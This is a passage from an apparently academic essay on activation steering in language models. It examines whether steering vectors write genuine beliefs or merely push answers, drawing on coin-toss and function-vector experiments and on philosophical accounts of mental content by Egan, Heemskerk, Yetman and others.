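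The researchers then used two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. A correct translation prompt paired "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt mismatched the same words, so the examples no longer showed the task. The researchers tested whether steering could restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt.

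For comparison, they took the activations at the last token of the correct prompt and inserted them into the shuffled prompt at the steering layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in each model. They treated the average effect of this edit on the log odds of the right answer as 100 percent and measured other edits against it.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
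|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations, steering layer and all later ones | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct prompt's activations, steering layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector, usual size | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Another task's function vector, usual size | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random vector of the same size | 17.5 | −31.6 |

The natural size of a change at that layer is the distance between the model's activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The function vectors that worked were 77 times the typical natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When the researchers shrank them to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Inserting the model's own activations from the correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect. So steering there didn't work by putting the model into the state that the correct prompt normally produces.

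In Llama, the vector's direction clearly mattered, since other vectors of the same size didn't help. But in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector.

Two further tests make it less likely that the vector created a lasting state. In the first, the researchers added a vector and subtracted it some layers later. If the model had already used the vector to form a lasting state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. It disappeared in all 14 cases unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the second, they let arbitrary labels stand for the right and wrong answers, then swapped the labels. Without steering, the models mostly followed the swap, but the effect of steering did not switch with the labels. So the vector wasn't supplying a general signal for "the correct answer".

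Shih and colleagues edited only the last token, so their tests could miss a task representation that the model stores at earlier positions or spreads over several layers. They also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there. Their results show that steering can succeed without reproducing a natural state, but not how often this happens.

The truth steering on TruthfulQA already raised the concern that a strong push may put a model into states that training never gave any content. That concern is more serious for a push 77 times the natural size.

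### Steering along a curve

A vector of reasonable size can also put a model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. If the model's natural states lie along a curve, moving in a straight line between two of them passes through states that aren't on the curve. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is well inside it.

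Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found such curves in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. When they varied the distribution's average from 300 to 700 and kept its spread fixed, the model's activations moved along a curve.

The researchers then tried to change the model's expected average from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between its mean activations for 300 and for 700. The average moved as intended, but the predictions also became much more spread out. When they steered along the curve instead, the spread changed little. A second method, based on a series of probes, kept the spread constant only for averages between 300 and 500.

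Someone who is fairly sure the numbers will be around 500 has a different belief from someone who expects the same average but is unsure. So the straight vector changed more than the researchers meant it to. To find out what the expected average causes, an interventionist would have to hold the spread constant, since the two can vary separately.

Leaving the curve may be natural, though. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the average of the numbers in a list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's own predictions also spread out before they settled, over about 300 tokens. A model may well pass through uncertainty as it moves from one belief to another. Steering differs because the researcher can leave the model in that uncertain state without giving it any new evidence to be uncertain about.

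Their experiments involved only numbers, and activations for true and false statements may not have the same shape. If they do curve, a vector that moves a model from "false" to "true" may also change the model's confidence.

### A path the model does not normally use

An older objection is that an edit can activate a normally dormant path and so make a model behave as if some feature had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

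A small invented network with three activations shows how. Its score for "true" equals the first activation plus twice the third. True statements produce (1, 1, 0) and false ones produce (−1, −1, 0). The second activation therefore carries information about truth, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the third activation, but it is zero for every statement.

A researcher might now test the direction (0, 1, 1). The reading along it is the sum of the last two activations, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so the direction looks like a truth direction. If she moves a false statement's activations along it until the reading is 1, they become (−1, 0, 1). The score for "true" is then −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, the same as for a true statement.

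The probe and the edit both succeed, but the first activation, which the network normally uses, still has its value for a false statement. The edit works because it turns on the third activation, which is unrelated to truth in ordinary text. In Woodward's terms, the edit changes the answer without going through the state that the researcher wanted to test.

Wu and colleagues replied that, by this definition, good explanations could count as illusions too, because a direction that a model uses can also have one part that affects later layers and another that doesn't. They attributed the illusions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda had found in practice to the way those three had trained and evaluated their edits. In the invented network, a researcher could settle the question by checking whether the third activation ever varies when she isn't editing it. She could also give the network further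 operations to perform, because one that read only the first activation would treat the edited statement as false.

### How much evidence is a belief worth?

Even if steering writes a state that later steps use, the new belief may respond to evidence quite differently from an ordinary one. Suppose that two people each want to predict a coin, and neither knows how likely it is to land heads. One has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. If they start with no preference among the possible rates, the probability of heads on the next toss is

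(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of tosses and k the number of heads. That gives 2/4 for the first person and 21/42 for the second, so both say 0.5.

Both then get the same 16 tosses, 12 of them heads. The first now has 13 heads in 18 tosses and predicts 14/20, or 0.70. The second has 32 heads in 56 tosses and predicts 33/58, or about 0.57. Their predictions were the same before these tosses, but the second was based on far more evidence.

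*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "content" for a belief's current prediction and "weight" for the number of new tosses the belief is worth. This sense of "content" is narrower than the usual one. Ordinarily, the content of both people's beliefs is that the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5, and the prediction is only the number 0.5.

To measure the weight of a model's belief, they vary the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in m new tosses, κ. They then fit the model's final prediction with the equation

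p = c + aπ + Sκ

The number a is how much the final prediction still depends on the old evidence, S is how much it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m·a/S

For the person who had seen 40 tosses and then saw 16 more, a is 40/58 and S is 16/58, so the weight is 16 × 40/16 = 40, the number of tosses she started with. The other person's weight is 2.

Ordinary beliefs in language models do not have the weight their evidence warrants. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses as either a full record or a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat either form as 64 tosses' worth of evidence. Depending on the model, the full record was weighted as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning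 before answering, they weighted both forms as 58 to 67 tosses.

So researchers should compare a steered belief both with an ideal belief and with one that the same model formed from text.

### Steered beliefs meet new evidence

Li and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations on records of coin tosses with 75 percent heads and on records with 25 percent. They added the vector once, at the last few positions of a 16-toss record, and measured how much this changed the model's probability of heads on the next toss. Then they followed the record with either 16 new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library. The table shows the percentage of that change that remained, with a range where they tried several settings.

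| Model | Steered belief after 16 new tosses | Ordinary belief after 16 new tosses | Steered belief after the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5 to 12 | 42 | 156 to 166 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 to 24 | 43 | 100 to 107 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34 to 61 | 29 | 59 to 60 |

An ideal observer who had seen 16 tosses would keep 18/34, or 53 percent, of her initial prediction after 16 more. An observer who kept only 12 percent would have started with less than one toss's worth of evidence.

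In the two smaller models, new evidence undid most of the steered change in belief, but the library passage left it in place. In Llama, the change grew after the passage. Li and colleagues suggest that the passage drew the model's attention away from the rest of the record, which gave the steered positions more influence.

In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief persisted at least as well as an ordinary one. It also affected a different kind of answer, the model's estimate of how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. Steering at 16 positions moved this estimate about half as much as ordinary evidence did. In the smaller models, steering barely changed the estimate.

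But the steered belief in Qwen3.8-27B didn't behave quite like an ordinary one either. In one setting, 61 percent of the change remained after 16 tosses and 60 percent after the library passage, so the tosses themselves seem to have barely weakened the belief.

The researchers could not judge steered beliefs in the other three models whose activations they could edit, because those models' predictions did not follow the ordinary records well enough.

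A person who woke up with a hunch about a coin, but no memory of any tosses, should drop the hunch quickly when evidence arrives. So steering may still have produced a belief in the smaller models, despite their results. But those results show that two states with the same answer can respond very differently to new evidence, which a researcher who looked only at the answer would have missed.

### Re-reading the evidence

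Li and colleagues propose that these models recompute the prediction from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. A steering vector changes some activations but adds no tosses to the text, so little supports the steered answer once new tosses arrive.

One experiment supports this. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 tosses, then blocked everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so it could have stored a running total in the activations for those 16. But with the block in place, the belief kept only about a third of its influence on the prediction and 29 percent of its weight.

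They also tried to add weight directly, by taking the difference between activations on records of 64 tosses and records of 8 and adding it to a short record. In Llama, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a long one.

Qwen3.8-27B may keep a steered belief because it is built differently from the other two models. Three of every four layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token, so an edit to that summary could last. But this is only one model, and it is larger and newer than the other two.

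The proposal helps explain why Shih and colleagues could rewrite a state when others apparently could not. Their models had learned to read the hidden bit at one position and compute the next bit from it. A model that works out its answer from the text each time may have no single stored belief for a vector to rewrite.

It also helps in judging the Bayesian account of steering. Li and colleagues left the vector in place at every position, as Bigelow and colleagues had done. In Llama, this added a constant amount to the log odds of heads, which new evidence didn't remove. The term a·m in Bigelow and colleagues' equation predicts this result.

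With personas, a change in prior belief should produce a constant shift of this kind, because there are only two hypotheses and evidence adds to the log odds the model started with. With a coin, earlier beliefs about its rate of heads should matter less as tosses accumulate. Suppose one observer has seen 12 heads in 16 tosses and another has seen 4 heads in 16. Their log odds for heads on the next toss differ by 1.91. If both then see 16 more tosses, half of them heads, the difference should fall to 0.96. If they see 64 more instead, again half heads, it should fall to 0.39. With a coin, then, a constant shift looks more like a continuing push on the answer than a changed belief about the coin.

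### Applying the tests to truth

Bigelow and colleagues steered personas, Shih and colleagues steered puzzle states and language tasks, Li and colleagues steered predictions about coins, and Sarfati and colleagues steered expected averages. None of them steered along a truth direction, but their results are reasons to test truth vectors in the same ways.

Truth may well differ from the coin case, because the evidence about a coin is in the prompt, while a model's information about Rome is mostly in its weights. If the model retrieves Rome's location again whenever a question depends on it, steering "Rome is in France" toward "true" would change the model's verdict on that sentence and little else. The model might undo the change without any later evidence in the prompt.

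A researcher could test this by steering once, at the end of the sentence, with a vector no larger than the natural difference between true and false statements. She could then ask the questions from the entailment test to vary what the model has to do next, as in the move-swap control. To measure the belief's weight, she would need a second, unsteered prompt with enough text about Rome being in France to give the sentence the same probability as steering does. After both prompts, she could add the same few sentences from an atlas that puts Rome in Italy. In a separate run, she could add a passage about something else instead.

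If the steered model changed all its answers to fit the new location, and revised them about as readily as the unsteered one, she would have good evidence that the vector had written a state that works like a belief. If only the answer about the original sentence changed, the vector had probably just pushed the answer. A model might also use the new location consistently but drop it at the first mention of an atlas. Its state would then have the right consequences for a belief about Rome, but almost no evidence behind it.

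## Is content part of the explanation, or a label supplied by interpreters?

Suppose adding a truth vector to "Rome is in France" made a language model place the Colosseum in France, predict French on Rome's station signs, and change its answers back after reading an atlas. Most people would say the model now represented Rome as being in France. Frances Egan, a philosopher who regards content as a gloss added by interpreters, could accept all of these results. She would deny only that a full explanation of them has to mention what the model's states represent.

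### Mathematics and its gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, draws her view from scientific theories of vision and movement. In one, by Shadmehr and Wise, the brain works out how to reach for something by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the difference is (3, 4). A sailor can use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure if he knows where his ship and the treasure lie relative to his home port.

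Egan infers that, for the purposes of such a theory, the mathematical function a mechanism computes determines what kind of mechanism it is. Its states represent numbers or vectors, which she calls mathematical content. Scientists assign one of the vectors a cognitive content, the position of a hand, because they want to know how people grasp cups. The same mechanism could do its subtraction in a hearing system, where scientists would assign it other cognitive contents.

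Egan's "theory proper" includes the vehicles, the operations on them, the function they compute, and general facts about an animal's surroundings. One such fact is that sharp changes in brightness usually mark something physical, such as the boundary of an object. Together these explain why computing the function helps the animal see or reach. The gloss shows readers how the mathematics answers the question they began with. Egan thinks science needs glosses but doesn't count them as part of the explanation.

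She illustrates this with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows instead, which also helps its owner see. A publisher who wants one textbook for both planets has the author write that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Readers find this confusing, so the publisher goes back to separate editions. Every edition describes the same mechanism, and they differ in what they say it represents only for the readers' convenience.

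The example makes a strong case because the mathematics describes the mechanism in any environment. If someone moved Visua to a third planet, a theory about edges might be useless, but the mathematics and some facts about the local light would still be enough to predict what the mechanism would do and whether it would help Visua.

Egan's view differs from content epiphenomenalism, which assumes that a state has a definite content. Egan thinks that no natural relation between a state and the world picks out a single content, so scientists' purposes have to help choose one. On her view, asking whether a state's content caused an answer partly mistakes a feature of how scientists describe the state for a feature of the state itself.

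### A vector labeled "truth"

On Egan's approach, the theory proper of a truth vector would describe the activations, the operations of the later layers, and how much the vector raises each output score. It would also include facts about the training text, such as the fact that people who write about Rome mostly put it in Italy. Together, these would explain why the model usually answers correctly and why steering makes it answer wrongly. The label "truth" would help readers see why the vector matters.

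A researcher who studies public opinion might call the same vector "commonly believed". As long as the two labels fit every result equally well, Egan has no reason to ask which is correct. If some results fit one label better than the other, the theory proper can record which one the scores follow.

Egan's view helps with the experiments in which Bertolazzi and colleagues added a vector for plausible statements and the models began to call invalid arguments valid. Someone who takes content to be part of the explanation has to decide whether those models confused truth with validity or whether the vector represented approval all along. Egan can instead ask what else the vector does. If it represents approval, for instance, adding it should also make a model more favorable toward poems and recipes, and researchers can check that without settling what the vector represents.

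Egan's view is harder to defend when it comes to numbers. An activation vector is itself an interpretation of electric charges, so by her definition it is mathematical content. She concedes that even this content has a practical rationale, since scientists choose functions they already understand. Why, then, do numbers belong in the theory while truth belongs in the gloss? Egan answers that the mathematical description applies in any environment. That is a good reason to prefer it, but a description can apply widely without identifying the cause. By the same standard, a description in terms of content might also belong in the theory if it applied widely enough.

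### Face cells with the same function

Egan sets two conditions for including content in the theory proper. First, scientists must use content to sort states into kinds, so that a state with different content would be a different kind. Second, some natural relation must determine the content, not the scientists' convenience. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both conditions and argues that content meets them in Chang and Tsao's study of monkeys.

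Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. They found that a face cell's response is roughly a dot product, the sum of the face's numbers after each is multiplied by a matching number for the cell. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance.

If each face were described by only two numbers, a face might have 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights (1, 0) would give 3, and a cell with weights (0, 1) would give 5. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be telling them apart by content.

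Egan could reply that multiplying by (1, 0) and multiplying by (0, 1) are different functions, since they give different results for the same face. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines a cell's numbers, which come from its responses to faces. That is true, but measured numbers are just as mathematical. The cells' responses also correlate regularly with faces, and Egan already counts such correlations as part of the theory proper.

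Heemskerk's argument about decoding is better. Correlations are too common to explain much. Faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognizing faces. He therefore limits a state's content to what earlier stages of the system can detect and later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it feeds respond the same way to any rate of 50 or more. An experimenter could use the neuron's firing rate to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so the difference would not be part of the content.

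A probe on a language model is likewise a decoder supplied by the experimenter. In the models tuned for Bayesian updating, a probe could still decode a belief from the upper layers, but changing the belief there no longer changed the recommendation. By Heemskerk's standard, what the probe found there would not count as content for that task.

Heemskerk also requires precise definitions. Chang and Tsao define "shape" by particular combinations of landmarks, such as the height of the eyes and the width of the face, but they never define "face", so he treats the claim that the cells represent faces as a gloss. By the same standard, "truth" is probably a gloss in much steering research, because researchers build the vectors from particular lists of sentences but use the word in its everyday sense. "Puts the city in the right country" would be closer to what a vector built from sentences about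 cities could represent.

Heemskerk's defense is also a problem for anyone who wants ordinary, wide content. The two Milton networks have identical activations, and nothing in either can detect which town's bridge it is about. Under his limits on content, both networks therefore seem to have the same content, although only one is right about its bridge.

### Does content identify the vehicle?

Shagrir objects that Egan can't keep computation in the theory while leaving content out. If content determines whether his electronic gate computes AND or OR, and content is a gloss, then the gate's function is partly a gloss too. But Egan holds that computational structures are real. She could avoid this conflict by leaving the choice between AND and OR out of the theory, but then she would have to leave out mathematical content as well.

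In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan replies that the deciding facts are causal, not semantic. This answer seems enough for a gate, but it does not settle which combinations of a transformer's numbers count as a vehicle.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise this problem for brains. Neuroscientists look for signals that vary with something they have chosen to study, such as a feature of a picture. They provisionally treat the signal as representing that feature, then revise their account of both the signal and what it represents. They might begin with one cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of spikes across a population of cells. Because content guides the search for vehicles, the signals that carry it, Mace and Roskies think Egan can't treat vehicles as real and contents as merely useful. They suspect her view will end up treating both the same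 way.

Truth directions seem to support the view that interpreters supply the content. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions has infinitely many directions, and researchers single one out using sentences they have labeled true or false. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many vectors steer equally well, which makes it even harder to say that researchers simply discovered the direction that carries the content.

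Still, the property that helps someone find a thing may not be the property that explains what it does. A metal detector finds a buried pipe because the pipe is metal, but the pipe carries water because it is hollow. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe some brain tissue in purely causal terms, but they object that it would leave out an essential part of how science works. Their objection is a good reason to include content in an account of research, but it doesn't show that content causes anything.

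Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains that when researchers labeled the board's squares "black", "white" and "empty", only nonlinear probes could read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations. When they used "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was enough. The researchers chose both sets of labels, but the network's own organization determined which set matched a simple direction in its activations.

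### What counts as a representation?

Yetman defends a more realistic view of representation in language models than Egan's. He argues that a state R of a system represents some feature z if it meets four conditions:

1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
3. Behavior: exploiting it enables robust behavior related to z, meaning behavior that survives small changes in circumstances.
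4. Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior.

Mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measures the first condition exactly. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and an activation is high for 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. Before we check the activation, our uncertainty about whether a statement is true is 1 bit. Afterward it averages 0.47 bits, so the activation carries 0.53 bits of information about truth.

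Yetman then writes that information "plays no causal role" and is not a substance that a system could literally use. A system exploits information when its behavior can depend on R in a way that suits what R is about. A person exploits the information in a map of Toronto by navigating with it, but not by mopping up spilled milk with it.

In the fourth condition, therefore, the vehicle, R, has the causal role. Yetman likewise says that the activations in steering are states of a physical processor, and that those states cause the model's behavior. In his account, content helps determine which vehicles count as representations, but it isn't an additional cause.

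Content does have an explanatory use. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. An explanation in terms of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route, but its representations of the feeder and the space around it explain all of them.

Yetman's conditions also leave open which content a state has. A state that carries information about what is true will usually also carry some about what is commonly believed. Where the two coincide, behavior related to one is also related to the other, so the same state could meet all four conditions for both. Yetman says he has not tried to explain what determines content in language models.

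As Yetman reports it, Jacqueline Harding's 2023 standard is similar but stricter in one respect. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for a particular task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Because the pattern can misrepresent the property, misrepresentation can explain why the system fails, just as correct representation can explain why it succeeds.

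Yetman objects that a map's accuracy does not by itself explain a driver's success or failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way around will reliably get lost, while a driver who never leaves the highways can rely on a map that is right only about highways. He also drops the restriction to one task, because a map should help explain trips from any part of the city to any other.

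Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are for belief in particular. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) says that, by these standards, the states should generally be true, fit together coherently, occur across different topics, and guide what the system does. The coherence standard resembles Fodor's tracking requirement. The accuracy standard fits the idea that the truth of beliefs explains success, which seems to give content a larger role in the explanation.

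Suppose a traveler believes that the station is on the left, turns left and catches her train. If the station had been on the right, the same belief would still have made her turn left, but she would have missed the train. The truth of her belief therefore helps explain why she caught the train, but not why she turned left. Egan can explain her success without appealing to content, by combining the cause of the turn with the location of the station.

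None of these standards gives content a causal role beyond that of its vehicle. They do rule out many states that a probe might find, because they require the system to use the state, not just contain it.

### Edit then translate, or translate then edit

Researchers can state more exactly what it means for a network to use a variable. They write down a simple algorithm and check whether editing the network has the same results as editing the algorithm. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it is for a system to carry out a computation.

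Here is an invented network that judges statements about two cities. It receives c, which is 1 for Rome and −1 for Paris, and d, which is 1 for Italy and −1 for France. It computes two activations:

h₁ = c − d, or 0 if that is negative

h₂ = d − c, or 0 if that is negative

Its score is 1 − h₁ − h₂, and it answers "yes" if the score is positive. For "Rome is in Italy", both activations are 0, the score is 1 and the answer is "yes". For "Rome is in France", the activations are (2, 0), the score is −1 and the answer is "no".

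The algorithm has one variable between its input and its answer, M, which is "match" if the city is in the country named and "no match" otherwise. The algorithm answers "yes" when M is "match". The translation from the network to the algorithm assigns M the value "match" when h₁ and h₂ are equal.

Now take "Rome is in France" and compare two procedures. In the first, edit the network by replacing (2, 0) with (0, 0), and then translate the result: M is "match" and the answer is "yes". In the second, translate the unedited run, which gives "no match", and then edit the algorithm by changing M to "match". The answer is again "yes". In symbols, the requirement is

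τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an edit to the network, ω(i) is the matching edit to the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. It has to hold for every edit that has a translation.

Suppose the network also has a third activation, b, which is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but which no later step reads. Reading M from b would work for every ordinary statement, but editing b would not change the network's output.

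| Edit to "Rome is in France" | Edit, then translate | Translate, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| Set (h₁, h₂) to (0, 0), and read M from whether they are equal | match, "yes" | match, "yes" |
| Set b to 1, and read M from b | match, "no" | match, "yes" |

So causal abstraction excludes b, which only accompanies the activations that produce the answer. It also treats (2, 0) and (0, 2) as the same value of M, because the difference between them never affects the answer.

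It doesn't establish that M is about cities. If c and d had come from the colors of two socks, the same equations would hold and M would mean that the socks matched. Geiger and colleagues openly take the contents of the inputs and outputs as given, then argue that the states in between get their contents from their causal role. Egan could accept everything in the table as part of her theory proper and treat the claim that M is about cities as part of the gloss.

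### Translations that prove too much

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. A variable may correspond to a mixture of many activations, so researchers have to redescribe the activations before looking for it. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs are matched or both are mismatched. Researchers found the expected algorithm in the network only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes, each a mixture of the original ones.

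A rotation is a mild redescription, but others are more suspicious. Take two circuits that solve the task:

- The first circuit compares the objects in pair one, compares the objects in pair two, and then compares the two results.
- The second circuit compares the objects in pair one, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of it compares the objects in pair two.

Both circuits count a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, and their final answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. In the second circuit, pair two matches exactly when the result for pair one equals the final answer. For example, if pair one is a mismatch and the final answer is 1, pair two must be a mismatch too. So we can translate the second circuit into the first, although the second circuit never compares the items in pair two. We can also translate edits, but awkwardly. To set the result for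 pair one to "match" without changing the result for pair two, we have to fix the value of one part of the second circuit and rewire another.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary of the assumptions, the network must give the right answers, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and have layers whose steps are roughly reversible. If no layer loses information, a complicated enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, even though the mapping attributes that computation to the network.

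Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, which is an assumption about how networks store information. Without it, they see no principled way to trade off a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

If any translation is allowed, an algorithm that checks whether a statement is true and one that checks whether most people believe it could both count as what the network does, provided both give the network's answers. The theorem doesn't undermine steering directly, because adding a steering vector is a simple linear edit. But it does mean that anyone who reports a truth variable has to say which translations they allowed.

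Geiger and colleagues accept that a network carries out an algorithm even when the translation is bizarre, because we could still, in principle, use the translation to control the network. But they don't think every such claim explains much. They judge a translation by how well it predicts what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A translation contrived to fit the original examples gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

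Geiger and colleagues hold that no single class of translations is right for every purpose. Linear translations have worked well so far, and they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable that needs a nonlinear one. But they expect that researchers will have to handle more complicated shapes, and the curves that Sarfati and colleagues found suggest the same.

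This concedes something to Egan, because what we want to predict depends on our interests, though our interests don't affect whether a translation predicts it. If someone had merely contrived a label for Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities, we would have no reason to expect a vector built from those sentences to work on sentences about Spanish words. The vector did work on them, which is some evidence that the network itself treats the two subjects alike.

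### Why belief needs evidence from behavior

Even a well-chosen translation may not show that a state is a belief. Friedman and Duede describe the usual approach as finding a state inside the model and calling it a belief if it has a list of features that beliefs have. They argue this is too fragile, because other attitudes share many of those features.

Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept that her client is honest while she defends him in court but refuse to lend him money. In the courtroom, her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other statements, just as a belief would. But unlike a belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, an acceptance varies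 with what is at stake.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones isn't designed to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede add that a model might hold different beliefs in different contexts, which a probe trained in one setting could also miss. They propose that researchers look for signs of an attitude across many settings with different tasks, stakes and evidence, and combine the results with what they learn from the model's internals.

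Behavior isn't enough either. Yetman imagines a woman called Maha who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every street or taken every right turn until she got there. Someone who knows only that she arrived can't tell which. To find out, we would have to change something inside her and see how her route changed. Steering lets researchers do this with a language model.

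A better experiment would combine steering with varied situations. Suppose a researcher steers a model to treat "The bridge can carry ten tons" as true. She asks about it in a quiz, then in a conversation with the driver of a loaded school bus, and then after an engineer reports that the bridge is cracked. The model might become more cautious with the driver just because its developers trained it to be careful about safety, so she would need to compare it with a second, unsteered model that had read a reliable document giving the ten-ton limit. If the two models agreed in the quiz but not about the bus, steering would have produced a different attitude than reading did, even if a probe gave the same result for both.
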